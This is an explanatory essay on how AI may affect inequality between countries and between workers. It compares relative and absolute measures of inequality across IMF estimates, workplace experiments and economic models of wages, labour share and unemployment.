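Cerutti and colleagues say that growth effects in advanced economies could be more than double those in low-income countries. Their main results only just support this. The American gain is exactly twice the low-income one, and the GDP-weighted average for all advanced economies is 4.9 percent, or 1.8 times the low-income gain. The ratio exceeds two only if the comparison includes a residual group of mostly poor countries, which gains 2.2 percent. The American gain is more than three times the low-income one in a scenario where export restrictions or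 shortages of advanced chips halve the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China.

The gains are far more unequal in dollars than in percentages. Multiplying each region's percentage gain by its share of world GDP gives advanced economies about $71 of every $100 in additional output, including $32 for the United States. The eight countries in the low-income group, which include Nigeria and Bangladesh and together have more people than the United States, get about $1.

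### What usage data show

Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, studied how people already use AI. They used five samples from January 2025 to February 2026, each of about a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic had matched the conversations to work tasks and, from August 2025, to countries. For each task, Fan and Nguyen took an estimate of the hours saved, scaled it up to all AI services, and valued the hours at local wages.

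By one estimate, AI was saving time worth $2.7 trillion a year by February 2026, or 3.4 percent of the combined GDP of 86 countries. The estimate ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion under other assumptions about total usage. The savings were worth 4.2 percent of GDP in high-income countries, about 0.6 percent in middle-income countries and 0.1 percent in low-income countries. High-income countries accounted for 96 percent of the total.

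Within poor countries, too, the savings went mostly to well-paid occupations. Fan and Nguyen measure this with an index that is 0 when savings match each occupation's share of employment and approaches 1 when they all go to the best-paid occupations. The index is a relative measure because it depends on shares, not sums of money. It was 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. This concentration may not last, since the index fell between November 2025 and February 2026 in 43 of the 81 countries with data for all three country-level samples.

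These estimates are rough. Claude estimated how long each task takes with and without AI, and the data leave out China and businesses that build Claude into their own software. The scaling also assumes that use of other chatbots is spread across countries in the same proportions as use of Claude. If people in poorer countries favour cheaper services, they save more time than estimated. Saved time also doesn't necessarily become extra output, because a worker may spend it on something less valuable or lose the job.

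The table applies both sets of results to the countries with $50,000 and $5,000 a person. It counts all the time savings as income and adds a case in which the poor country's percentage gain equals the American gain in the model.

| | Rich country's gain | Poor country's gain | Ratio (10 before) | Gap ($45,000 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, optimistic scenario | $2,700 | $135 | 10.26 | $47,565 |
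| Model, equal percentage gains | $2,700 | $270 | 10 | $47,430 |
| Time savings, early 2026 | $2,100 | $5 | 10.41 | $47,095 |

Inequality rises by both measures in the two rows based on the IMF estimates, so the conclusion that AI favours rich countries does not depend on the choice between them. The choice does affect judgements of how much policy can do. Cerutti and colleagues recommend that poor countries invest in digital infrastructure and skills, and in their simulations better preparedness narrows the difference in growth without closing it. Equal percentage gains would eliminate the whole increase in relative inequality but only about 5 percent of the widening in dollars, because most of that widening comes from the rich country's larger starting income. The poor country's income would have to rise by 54 percent to keep the gap at $45,000.

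The relative effect is also small compared with ordinary catch-up growth. If the poor country is growing four percentage points faster each year, the difference between gains of 5.4 and 2.7 percent delays its catch-up by about eight months. The same calculation using the time savings gives a delay of a year. Neither effect would reverse the long decline in relative inequality between countries unless AI also changes why poor countries grow faster.

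### The argument that automation ends catch-up growth

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that AI could leave whole nations poorer. Poor countries compete in the world economy with abundant labour and natural resources, and AI may reduce the need for both. The prices of what they sell would then fall relative to the prices of what they buy. A government can tax the winners within its borders to compensate the losers, but no institution does the same between countries.

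The simplest case is a poor country that exports natural resources. Korinek and Stiglitz describe an economy in which rich countries combine their skilled workers with these resources, whose owners receive a fixed share of world output. New technology can lower that share. If it fell from 20 to 10 percent, world output would have to double before the exporter recovered its old income. The exporter could therefore become poorer while both the relative and absolute gaps with rich countries widen.

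Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel restate the argument for an economy in which machines can do all work. They argue that poor countries have grown faster because they had plenty of labour and little equipment, so each imported machine raised output a great deal. If machines no longer need workers, this advantage disappears, and a country's income depends on how much capital its people own. Relative incomes then stay roughly proportional to each country's initial capital per person. Oil and minerals would help only a few countries, since natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income and foreigners own many of those in the developing world.

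Under a relative measure, inequality between countries in this future stops falling and stays constant. Under an absolute measure it rises rapidly, because at a growth rate of 10 percent a year every money gap doubles in about seven years. Relative inequality would also jump at first if poor countries are proportionally further behind rich ones in capital than in income. A country with a tenth of a rich country's income but a twentieth of its capital would end up with a twentieth of its income. Foreign-owned factories in the poorer country would raise its GDP, but most of the profits would go abroad.

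Cheap labour is only part of what lets poor countries catch up with rich ones. Trammell and Patel say that the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, but by Ravallion's account, inequality between countries was still pushing world inequality up until about 1990. Poor countries had cheap labour for that whole period, so it can't have been enough by itself. According to *That Silly Inequality Debate*, the poorest countries, where labour is cheapest, hardly grew at all while India and China took off. Institutions, education and access to foreign markets must have mattered too, and Trammell and Patel acknowledge that the first two are hard to get right.

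Their conclusion, however, requires only that poor countries can't catch up without a labour advantage, not that having one guarantees success. This weaker premise has some historical support. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Artificial Intelligence Could Mean Technological Advancement But Only for a Privileged Few*, Korinek and Stiglitz point out that dozens of countries escaped poverty through exports that relied heavily on cheap labour. The countries that grew rich without it mostly had oil. The two IMF estimates can't settle the question because neither models the replacement of workers.

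The gap between rich and poor countries also depends on how complete automation is. If some important work still requires people, Trammell and Patel expect demand for labour to soar, and countries with many workers might then gain the most. In the meantime, Cerutti and colleagues note that poor countries could also gain by skipping a stage of development, as Kenya did with M-Pesa, a mobile payment system that spread to people who had never had a bank branch nearby. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built an advanced model at low cost and released it openly, as a sign that poor countries may not need the most expensive chips.

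Even under full automation, poor countries have one way to catch up, which is to save a larger share of their income than rich countries do. When capital produces everything, a country's income grows at roughly the return on capital multiplied by the share of income it saves. If the return is 20 percent, a poor country that saves half its income grows by 10 percent a year, and a rich one that saves 40 percent grows by 8 percent. If the poor country starts with a tenth of the rich country's income, it would catch up after about 115 years, but the absolute income gap would widen for the first 104. Within countries, Trammell and Patel think the opposite pattern is more likely, since richer households have historically saved a larger share of their income.

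## Experiments on AI and gaps between workers

Much of the hope that AI will reduce inequality within countries comes from studies that compare how much stronger and weaker workers gain from using it. In most of these studies, the weaker workers gain more. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, describes a popular view, based on four of them, that AI is "the great equalizer".

In the largest experiment, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents while their employer was introducing an AI assistant. The assistant monitored each chat and suggested replies, according to *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* (2024). *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents resolved 15 percent more issues an hour on average.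 Novices and less skilled agents gained 30 to 34 percent, while the most experienced gained little. Lichtinger adds that the most experienced agents worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals two writing tasks each, such as a press release or a delicate email, in early 2023. Half could use ChatGPT for the second task. Evaluators marked the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who could use ChatGPT. People with low marks on the first task gained one to two points from ChatGPT, people with high marks kept them, and both groups finished about ten minutes sooner.

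In the third study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), 385 consultants at Boston Consulting Group planned the launch of a new drink without AI and then completed 18 tasks about launching a shoe, some with GPT-4 and some without. On a scale of 1 to 10, the average mark for the shoe tasks was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with it, and 5.86 with AI and a short course in using it. Lichtinger quotes the best-known figures, from the 2023 working paper, in which the weaker half of the AI users improved by 43 percent and the stronger half by 17 percent.

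All three studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, and AI has changed a great deal since then. In late 2025, Cruces and colleagues ran an experiment in Argentina using GPT-4.1. They asked 1,174 adults to read several sources about a business problem and answer an email from their boss. Without AI, people with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than people with less. AI raised the scores of the less educated by 1.242 standard deviations and of the more educated by 0.834, which cut the gap to 0.139.

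Other studies have found the opposite. Cruces and colleagues cite a 2026 study of more than 160,000 software developers, which found that the productivity gains went mainly to experienced developers. They also cite an experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, where AI advice helped those whose businesses were already doing well and hurt the others. When stronger performers gain and weaker ones gain nothing or lose, inequality rises by any measure.

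### Logarithms and levels

Issues resolved per hour has a true zero, so both ratios and differences are meaningful. Suppose a novice resolves 2 issues an hour and a veteran 3, and AI raises the novice to 2.6 but leaves the veteran at 3. The ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.15 and the difference from 1 to 0.4. If the strongest workers' output stays the same and nobody overtakes them, the ratio and difference between them and other workers always move in the same direction.

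Relative and absolute measures can disagree when everyone gains. Suppose AI raises a novice's output from 2 to 2.4 issues per hour and a faster veteran's from 4 to 4.6. Economists often estimate such effects in logarithms, which amounts to comparing percentage gains, because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio. The effect is 0.18 for the novice and 0.14 for the veteran, so AI seems to have narrowed the gap. In levels, the novice gained 0.4 issues per hour and the veteran 0.6, so AI seems to have widened it. Even "AI helped everyone equally" can mean equal effects in logarithms or in levels.

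Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, split the effect of an AI tool into a part that doesn't depend on a worker's expertise and a part that grows with it. In a simple version, a worker who produces x without AI produces a + (1 + b)x with it. If a and b are both positive, the ratio between two workers' output falls, because of a, and the difference grows by the fraction b. Because a doesn't affect the difference, an experiment in which the difference shrinks implies a negative b, meaning that AI has made skill count for less. In the Argentine experiment, b would be about −0.75.

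The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of measure. If one writer takes 20 minutes for a task, another takes 35, and both save ten minutes, the difference between their times stays at 15 minutes. Measured in tasks per hour, the faster writer's output rises from 3 to 6 and the slower writer's from 1.7 to 2.4, so both the ratio and the difference grow.

The weaker half of the consultants gained 43 percent and the stronger half 17 percent, so the absolute difference between them narrowed only if the stronger half's starting score was less than 43/17, or about 2.5, times the weaker half's. If the two halves started at 4 and 5, they would end at 5.72 and 5.85, and the difference would shrink from 1 to 0.13. If they started at 2 and 6, they would end at 2.86 and 7.02, and the difference would grow slightly, from 4 to 4.16. Because one firm had selected all the consultants so carefully,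 their starting scores are unlikely to have been that far apart, and the difference very probably narrowed.

### Marks on a fixed scale

This calculation treats marks as if they were money. Zero income means no income, but researchers choose where a marking scale starts. Suppose AI raises a weak worker's mark from 2 to 3 and a strong worker's from 6 to 8.5. The ratio of the strong worker's mark to the weak worker's falls from 3 to 2.83. If the researchers had numbered the same ten grades from 11 to 20, the marks would have risen from 12 to 13 and from 16 to 18.5, and the ratio would have risen from 1.33 to 1.42. The difference grows from 4 to 5.5 on both scales.

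GPT-4 also graded the consultants' work, and it was more generous than the human graders. People without AI averaged 7.10 from GPT-4 and 4.38 from the humans. The gain from AI was similar in points, at 1.31 to 1.48 with the human grades and 1.22 to 1.35 with GPT-4's. As a percentage of the average score without AI, the gain was 30 to 34 percent with the human grades and 17 to 19 percent with GPT-4's.

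The argument about currencies thus rules out ratios when it is applied to marks. Only the unit of money is a convention, but the zero of a marking scale is one too, so a measure of inequality in marks has to be translation-invariant, meaning that adding the same number to every mark leaves it unchanged.

Cruces and colleagues divide every score by the standard deviation among less educated people without AI, so the unit stays the same when AI changes the spread of scores. If they also subtract that group's average, as is usual, the group starts at exactly zero and the ratio between the two education groups is undefined. They can then report only the difference between the groups, which fell by three quarters.

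Differences in marks are comparable only if going from 3 to 4 is as big an improvement as going from 8 to 9, which graders can't guarantee.

A maximum score distorts both the absolute and the relative gap between workers. Suppose AI improves a weak and a strong worker's output by 2 points each, from 5 and 9, on a scale that stops at 10. Their scores would be 7 and 11 without the limit, but are recorded as 7 and 10. The difference therefore appears to fall from 4 to 3 when it has not changed, and the ratio falls from 1.8 to 1.43 instead of 1.57. This may partly explain Noy and Zhang's finding that high scorers kept their marks, since their scale ended at 7. Cruces and colleagues checked for the problem and found that scores with AI remained dispersed instead of bunching at the top.

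The share of correct answers cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent. If one group gets 90 percent right and another gets 80, the ratio between the groups is 1.125 for right answers and 2 for wrong ones. If AI halves everybody's errors, the ratio for right answers falls to 1.06, the ratio for wrong answers stays at 2, and the difference falls from 10 points to 5. The other experiment with consultants measured the share of correct answers. On a business case chosen to mislead GPT-4, 84 percent of people without AI got the right answer, compared with 60 to 71 percent of those with it.

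### Who gained and how far apart people ended up

The studies mostly group people by how well they did before using AI, then compare the groups' gains. This can give a different answer from measuring how spread out everyone's final results are. Among the consultants, AI helped the weaker half more, but scores were more spread out among those who used it. The standard deviation was 0.45 without AI, 0.61 with AI, and 0.52 with AI and training.

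AI can change which workers do well. Noy and Zhang found that the correlation between a person's marks on the two tasks was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, so a person's earlier mark was a much weaker predictor of the later one. The correlation shows whether the same people stay ahead. It is neither a relative nor an absolute measure of the gap between them, because it does not change if all marks are doubled or all rise by a point.

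Some of the consultants' 43 percent gain may also have nothing to do with AI. It is the difference between AI users' marks for the drink and their later marks for the shoe. Some people land in the bottom half because they had a bad day and would do better next time anyway, just as some lucky people in the top half would do worse. Readers of One Useful Thing, the newsletter of the study's co-author Ethan Mollick, raised this problem and suggested checking whether the weaker half of the people without AI improved too. The version published in 2026 still reports that the weaker half gained more, but it no longer gives the two percentages. Noy and Zhang's result is safer because they compared AI users with people who had the same first mark but no AI.

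They attribute the narrowing largely to workers of different ability submitting text written by ChatGPT. Almost everyone who used it submitted its text with little or no editing, and their marks were no higher than those for raw ChatGPT output.

### A gap that narrows and then widens

If the gap narrows because AI replaces the weaker worker's effort first, it may not keep narrowing as AI improves. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2026) models this possibility. Each worker has a job with two tasks and a skill level for each. In the basic case, output is the square root of the product of the two skills, so being better at one task makes skill at the other more valuable. When a machine can do one of the tasks, workers use it only if it does that task better than they do.

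Suppose the weaker worker has skills of 1 and 2.25 and the stronger has 4 and 9. The table shows what happens as a machine gets better at the first task.

| Machine's skill at the first task | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 1.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 16 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

Until the machine's skill reaches 4, only the weaker worker uses it, and the gap narrows by both measures. After that both use it, and the stronger worker benefits more because they are better at the task the machine can't do. The ratio then stays at 2, but the difference grows. It returns to its original size when the machine's skill reaches 9 and keeps growing beyond that point.

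The well-known result that inequality falls and then rises is therefore about differences. Benzell and Myers use "relative" for the signed difference and "absolute" for its size without the sign, so neither is a ratio. They leave out indices such as the Gini because comparisons in their model always involve the same context, but the choice of measure still matters because average output in the table grows from 3.75 to 9.

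If one task can make up for the other more easily than in the basic case, the ratio keeps falling toward 1 while the difference grows. If it is harder, the difference still grows and the ratio eventually rises too, because the task left to humans becomes the bottleneck.

Whether a machine narrows, reverses or widens a gap also depends on whether the same people are good at both tasks. Suppose the stronger worker has skills of 4 and 1 and the weaker has 1 and 2.25, giving outputs of 2 and 1.5. A machine with a skill of 4 at the first task raises the weaker worker's output to 3 and leaves the stronger worker's at 2, so the order reverses. A machine with a skill of 2.25 at the second task raises the stronger worker's output to 3 and leaves the weaker worker's at 1.5, so the gap widens.

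Mental skills tend to go together. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between the mathematical and verbal test scores of 1,618 Americans. Combined with AI that was better than the weakest workers but not the best, this would explain why the gap between workers narrowed in seven of the ten experiments they list. It also suggests that the narrowing was temporary. The model predicts wider differences in output as AI overtakes the best workers at some tasks, until AI can do the remaining tasks too. If machines do both tasks better than anybody, the gap disappears, but there is no longer a reason to employ either worker.

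The model is limited as a forecast because it assumes that workers always know when AI is better than they are, and the consultants misled by GPT-4 did not. It also assumes that jobs stay fixed, although employers can rearrange them. Skills may be less correlated within a firm than in the population, because if a firm hires only people of similar overall ability, those who are better at one task are often worse at the other. So an experiment in one company can show AI narrowing the gaps between workers when it would widen them across the profession, or the reverse.

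### From output to pay

A narrower gap in output does not always mean a narrower gap in pay, even in an experiment. Noy and Zhang paid most participants a dollar per point, so for them a narrower gap in scores meant a narrower gap in pay. Cruces and colleagues ranked participants only against others with the same level of education and the same access to AI, and paid the top, middle and bottom thirds different amounts. Average pay was therefore about the same for both education groups, with or without AI, regardless of the gap in scores.

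Lichtinger's main objection is that people in these experiments all do the same task, while most inequality in pay is between people who do different ones. Suppose two consultants earn 80,000 and 100,000 and a cleaner earns 25,000. If AI raises the consultants' pay to 110,000 and 115,000 and leaves the cleaner's unchanged, the gap between the consultants shrinks from 20,000 to 5,000. But the gap between the average consultant and the cleaner grows from 65,000 to 87,500, and the ratio from 3.6 to 4.5. GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US* similarly argues that AI could raise productivity mostly for people who already earn more. Lichtinger's objection also applies within a profession, because junior and senior lawyers, for example, do different work.

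The experiments also leave out people who lose their jobs. Suppose a company has ten novices who each resolve 2 issues an hour and ten veterans who each resolve 3, for a total of 50. If AI raises the novices' rate to 2.6, the total rises to 56. If customers still bring only 50 issues an hour, the company can dismiss two novices and keep up. An experiment would record a narrower gap in both relative and absolute terms but miss the two people who lost their whole wage. Lichtinger and a co-author found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. In testimony to the US Senate, Rinehart (2026) warned that the workers AI is most likely to replace are not the ones who gain from using it.

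The experiments miss one effect that could reduce inequality. If AI lets less trained people do skilled work, more of them can enter well-paid occupations, and the extra competition holds down pay there. Lichtinger and a co-author estimate that this effect compresses wages, while productivity gains tend to spread them out. Which effect is stronger depends on the whole labour market, so an experiment on a single task can't settle it.

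## Forecasts of wages and displacement

Economists use models of the whole economy to forecast what happens to pay when most employers adopt AI at the same time. In two detailed models, one of Britain and one of the United States, AI makes wages more equal. Average pay hardly changes in the British model but can rise by more than a quarter in the American one. Whether the gap in pounds or dollars narrows depends on average pay as well as on the ratio of high to low wages, so it has to be calculated separately for each forecast.

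### Wages and wealth in Britain

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), an IMF working paper, uses a survey of the jobs, pay and wealth of 28,588 British employees between 2016 and 2020. It ranks occupations by how far AI's abilities overlap with those the job needs, and counts as exposed the top-ranked occupations that together cover 30 percent of all hours worked. About 60 percent of workers at the 90th income percentile have exposed jobs, compared with 15 percent at the 10th. By contrast, earlier automation of routine work exposed nearly half of the lowest earners and fewer than a fifth of the highest.

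Their model treats each percentile of the income distribution as a separate group of workers who make their own product. AI raises the share of a group's tasks that machines do, and it raises that share most in exposed groups. This affects incomes in three ways:

- **Displacement** lowers a group's wages, because less of the value of its product goes to labour.
- **Productivity** raises everyone's wages, because cheaper production increases output and therefore demand for every product.
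- **Returns on capital** rise, because firms want more machines than savers will pay for at the old rate of return. The extra income goes to people who own shares and other business assets.

Suppose output grows by 10.6 percent. A group whose share of its product's value falls from 60 to 50 percent earns 7.8 percent less (50/60 × 1.106 = 0.922). A group that keeps its 60 percent earns 10.6 percent more.

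Nobody knows how many tasks AI will take over, so Rockall and colleagues assumed that it would raise the capital share by 5.5 percentage points between 2014 and 2048, as much as automation did between 1980 and 2014. In their model, output then grows by 10.6 percent and average wages by 0.2 percent. The wage Gini falls by 1.73 points, where a point is 0.01, because high earners lose the most work to AI. The wealth Gini rises by 7.18 points. The highest earners own most of the capital, and their extra capital income more than makes up for their lower wages.

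### The gap in pounds

If average pay grows by a fraction g, the absolute Gini falls only if the ordinary Gini falls by more than g/(1 + g) of its starting value. Rockall and colleagues publish changes in the Gini but not its starting value. In their main result, the absolute Gini falls whatever the starting value, because average wages grow by only 0.2 percent and the Gini falls by 1.73 points. Even from the highest possible Gini, 100 points, a fall of about 0.2 points would offset that wage growth. If the wage Gini started at 35 points, for example, the absolute Gini would fall by 4.8 percent.

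The paper also includes versions of the model with other assumptions about what AI does:

| Version | Wage Gini (points) | Average wage | Absolute wage Gini | Wealth Gini (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation, 1980–2014 | +2.05 | +0.2% | rises | +6.89 |
| AI replaces workers in some tasks | −1.73 | +0.2% | falls | +7.18 |
| AI also makes some workers more valuable | −0.22 | +0.2% | falls slightly | +7.16 |
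| The same, with extra productivity growth | −0.22 | +1.6% | rises | +7.16 |
| Firms choose how much AI to adopt | −3.91 | −0.5% | falls | +13.67 |

In the third and fourth rows, AI takes over tasks but also helps workers in some occupations. Those occupations tend to be well paid, so most of the fall in the wage Gini disappears. The fourth row adds productivity gains for everybody. Average wages then rise by 1.6 percent, and the absolute Gini rises unless the wage Gini started below 14 points, which is far lower than in any real labour market. This is the only AI version in which the two measures of wage inequality disagree, and it also has the best outcome for average wages.

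In the last row, firms adopt more AI because replacing expensive workers saves more money. The capital share rises by 10.2 percentage points and output by 20.7 percent, but average wages fall slightly.

Relative wealth inequality rises in every row, and absolute wealth inequality almost certainly does too, because households in this kind of model hold more wealth when returns are higher.

These figures compare a world with AI to the same world without it. Comparing 2048 with 2014 gives a different answer, because wages would also grow for other reasons. If they grew by 1 percent a year, they would be 40 percent higher after 34 years. With a starting Gini of 35 points, the absolute wage Gini in 2048 would be about 5 percent lower than without AI but about a third higher than in 2014. A forecast that AI will narrow the money gap could therefore be correct even if the gap widens for three decades.

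### A tax on capital

Rockall and colleagues also simulated a 15 percent tax on capital, with the revenue shared equally among households. Counting these payments as wages, they report a 3.4-point fall in the wage Gini. Without the payments, the wage Gini rises by 0.70 points, because the tax discourages firms from using AI to replace highly paid work. The wealth Gini falls by 3.74 points, output by 26.9 percent and average wages by 11.8 percent.

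After the tax and the payment, the absolute Gini is 9 to 10 percent lower for any starting wage Gini between 25 and 40 points. The payment, like the equal grants, does not affect the absolute Gini, which falls only because wages are lower, as in the slump. The relative Gini also falls, but because of the payment and despite a small rise in wage inequality.

The tax lowers output by 26.9 percent, a very large loss for a tax of this size. AI had raised output by 20.7 percent before the tax, so the economy ends up about 12 percent smaller than it was before AI. The tax applies to all capital, not just AI, so firms that never adopted AI also use fewer machines. The lowest earners are still better off once they receive the payment, but households together lose more than twice what the tax raises. Rockall and colleagues did not look for the best tax. They mention that progressive taxes on wages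 would not distort the return on capital, but also would not apply to the capital income that drives wealth inequality.

### When average wages rise by a quarter

The American model predicts more equal wages for a different reason. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, argue that AI makes many tasks easier, which lets less skilled workers compete for jobs they could not do before. This effect, which they call simplification, is the economy-wide counterpart of the experimental finding that AI helped weaker workers most.

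In the model, each worker has five kinds of skill: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. Workers are less productive at tasks that demand more skill than they have, and they learn by doing such tasks. Each year workers choose among 93 occupations, and changing occupation costs them the equivalent of 29 percent of their wage. Althoff and Reichardt estimated these relationships from a government survey that has followed a group of Americans through their careers since 1979. They then had language models rate 19,530 work tasks on how much time AI would save, whether AI could do the task alone, and how much skill the task would still require.

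The forecasts cover slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the moderate scenario, AI can do 22 percent of tasks alone and average wages rise by 27.6 percent. The 90–10 ratio, the wage at the 90th percentile divided by the wage at the 10th, falls by 24 percent, compared with 13 percent under slow progress and 33 percent under rapid progress. Without simplification, wage inequality would rise slightly.

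The estimated gain in average wages has changed between versions. Fox Business reported a gain of 21 percent, and an earlier version by Althoff and Reichardt (2025) gave 24 percent. Inequality falls substantially in all three versions. If average wages rise by 21 percent, the ordinary Gini has to fall by more than 17 percent for the absolute Gini to fall too. If they rise by 27.6 percent, the ordinary Gini has to fall by more than 22 percent.

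Althoff and Reichardt publish the Gini before AI but not after it. The later Gini can be estimated from the 90–10 ratio by assuming that wages follow a lognormal distribution, a common approximation in which the logarithms of wages form a bell curve. The model's 90–10 ratio before AI is 2.96, which implies a Gini of 0.235, close to the model's 0.24. Wages in the survey are more unequal, with a 90–10 ratio of 4.01. The table applies the model's percentage changes to both starting points.

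| Starting 90–10 ratio | Average wage | Ratio after AI | Estimated Gini | Absolute Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.96 (model) | +27.6% | 2.25 | 0.235 → 0.177 | −4% |
| 4.01 (survey) | +27.6% | 3.05 | 0.298 → 0.241 | +3% |
| 2.96, with adoption costs | +0.3% | 2.52 | 0.235 → 0.201 | −14% |
| 4.01, with adoption costs | +0.3% | 3.41 | 0.298 → 0.265 | −11% |

In the first two rows, the fall in relative inequality and the rise in average pay almost cancel out, so the absolute Gini barely moves and even its direction is uncertain. For someone who judges inequality by absolute differences, this is much better than most periods of growth, in which the absolute Gini rises steeply. It does not do so here because low earners get most of the gains, while wages at the 99th percentile hardly change. The gap between those top earners and anyone who gains more than a little therefore narrows in both relative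 and absolute terms.

The last two rows include the cost of adopting AI, which Althoff and Reichardt estimated from surveys of who uses it at work. Adoption uses up about a quarter of a worker's output on average, and slightly more for those who learn slowly. With this cost included, average wages rise by only 0.3 percent and the 90–10 ratio falls by 15 percent instead of 24. The outcome is therefore worse for equality by this relative measure, but the absolute Gini falls at least three times as much. Someone who judged the forecasts by the absolute Gini alone would prefer the one in which average wages barely rise.

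Both models leave out unemployment, and the American one also leaves out income from capital. The American model takes the ratings of AI's abilities as given, although language models produced them by predicting future progress, which is mostly guesswork. The size of the wage gain is therefore much less certain than its rough pattern.

### Labour's share and labour's income

Many warnings about AI concern the labour share. Total pay is the labour share multiplied by output, so it can rise even when the share falls. If the share falls from s₀ to s₁, total pay rises whenever output grows by a factor larger than s₀/s₁. For example, if the share falls from 60 to 45 percent, total pay rises if output grows by more than a third (60/45 = 1.33).

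The rule explains why average wages hardly change in the British model. The published changes imply an initial labour share of about 58.5 percent, which falls by 5.5 points to 53 percent. Output would have to grow by 10.4 percent to keep total pay constant, and it grows by 10.6 percent.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describe three possible paths for the American economy up to 2030. AI does 4 percent of the economy's tasks by then in the modest scenario, 12 percent in the substantial one and 30 percent in the extreme one. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. In their survey of 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do, the median answers were close to the substantial scenario.

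| In 2030, compared with no AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Output growth needed to keep total pay constant | +1.0% | +7.0% | +32.7% |
| Total pay | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
| Total capital income | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |

In the extreme scenario, output grows by almost exactly enough to keep total pay constant. The rule implies a tiny fall in total pay and the paper reports a tiny rise, probably because the paper adds up wage bills instead of multiplying the share by output. For every $100 the economy would have produced without AI, workers would have received $60 and owners of capital $40. With AI, workers still get about $60 and owners get about $73.

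Whether workers seem to gain also depends on what their pay is compared with, even among people who accept the same forecast. In the extreme scenario, the economy grows by 49.3 percent between 2024 and 2030, well over the third needed to offset the fall in labour's share of output, so total pay in 2030 is about 12 percent higher than in 2024. Without AI, the economy would have grown by 12.7 percent over the same period, and total pay would have risen by about as much.

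Total pay rises so little because capital is scarce in the short run. In the substantial scenario, AI's cost savings would raise wages by 5.5 percent if firms could get as much capital as they wanted at the old price. Korinek and colleagues assume that they can't, so the rental price of capital rises by 4.6 percent, which offsets most of the gain and leaves wages about 2 percent higher. If the supply of capital were even less responsive to price, average wages could fall. If it were fully responsive, as many economists expect in the long run, the whole gain would go to wages in this model, but the labour share would still fall.

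Workers become poorer only if output fails to grow enough to offset the fall in their share of it. If the labour share falls from 60 to 30 percent, output must double to keep pay level, and if it falls from 60 to 1 percent, output must grow sixtyfold. If machines could do all the work, wages could therefore buy as much as they do now even as the labour share fell almost to zero and the money gap between workers and owners became enormous.

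### Who loses work

Total pay also does not show a large change in who receives it. Korinek and colleagues divide workers into cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, and all others, such as construction and care. In the extreme scenario, cognitive wages are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and other wages are 33.6 percent higher.

These wage changes create inequality in the model because everybody starts with the same wage. In reality, cognitive workers usually earn more. If cognitive workers started at 100 and other workers at 60, their wages would end up at 88.5 and 80.2. The ratio would fall from 1.67 to 1.10 and the gap from 40 to 8, so inequality between the two groups would fall by both measures. Whether inequality rises or falls here depends on the starting wages, not on the choice of measure.

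Displacement leaves some people with no wage, and most forecasts of wage inequality exclude them. In the extreme scenario, unemployment rises from 3.8 to 11.9 percent among all workers and reaches 17.9 percent among cognitive workers. If a fraction u of workers earn nothing and the wage Gini of the rest is G, the Gini of the whole group is u + (1 − u)G. In the American survey, G is 0.32. If G stayed the same, the extreme scenario's rise in unemployment would increase the Gini of all workers from 0.346 to 0.401, ignoring unemployment benefits. That is 5.5 points, about three times the fall Rockall and colleagues expect among people with jobs. The absolute Gini would rise by about 6 percent if the average wage of those in work stayed the same. In the substantial scenario, where unemployment reaches 4.6 percent, the Gini would rise by only half a point.

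Unemployment in the model depends on how easily people can change occupations. Korinek and colleagues found that 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job between 2010 and 2019 took one outside cognitive work. They assume that such moves would be much harder if a large part of the workforce attempted them at once, since a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. Workers in the American model can also change occupations, but they are never unemployed, so office jobs in that model can shrink sharply without unemployment rising.

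### What pay and jobs data show so far

In a July 2026 speech, Barr said there was little evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy, but he cited some evidence that it had made certain occupations harder for young people to enter. Korinek and colleagues, writing in September, likewise describe AI's effects on the labour market as muted despite rapid growth in its use, and the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed.

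The evidence that jobs are changing is stronger. Althoff and Reichardt measured how much specialist vocabulary American job advertisements contain. Until 2022, this index followed the same trend in occupations where they expected AI to simplify the work as in others. By early 2026, it had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations more for each standard deviation of expected simplification. This fits their explanation of why wages might become more equal, but it is not evidence that wages have done so.

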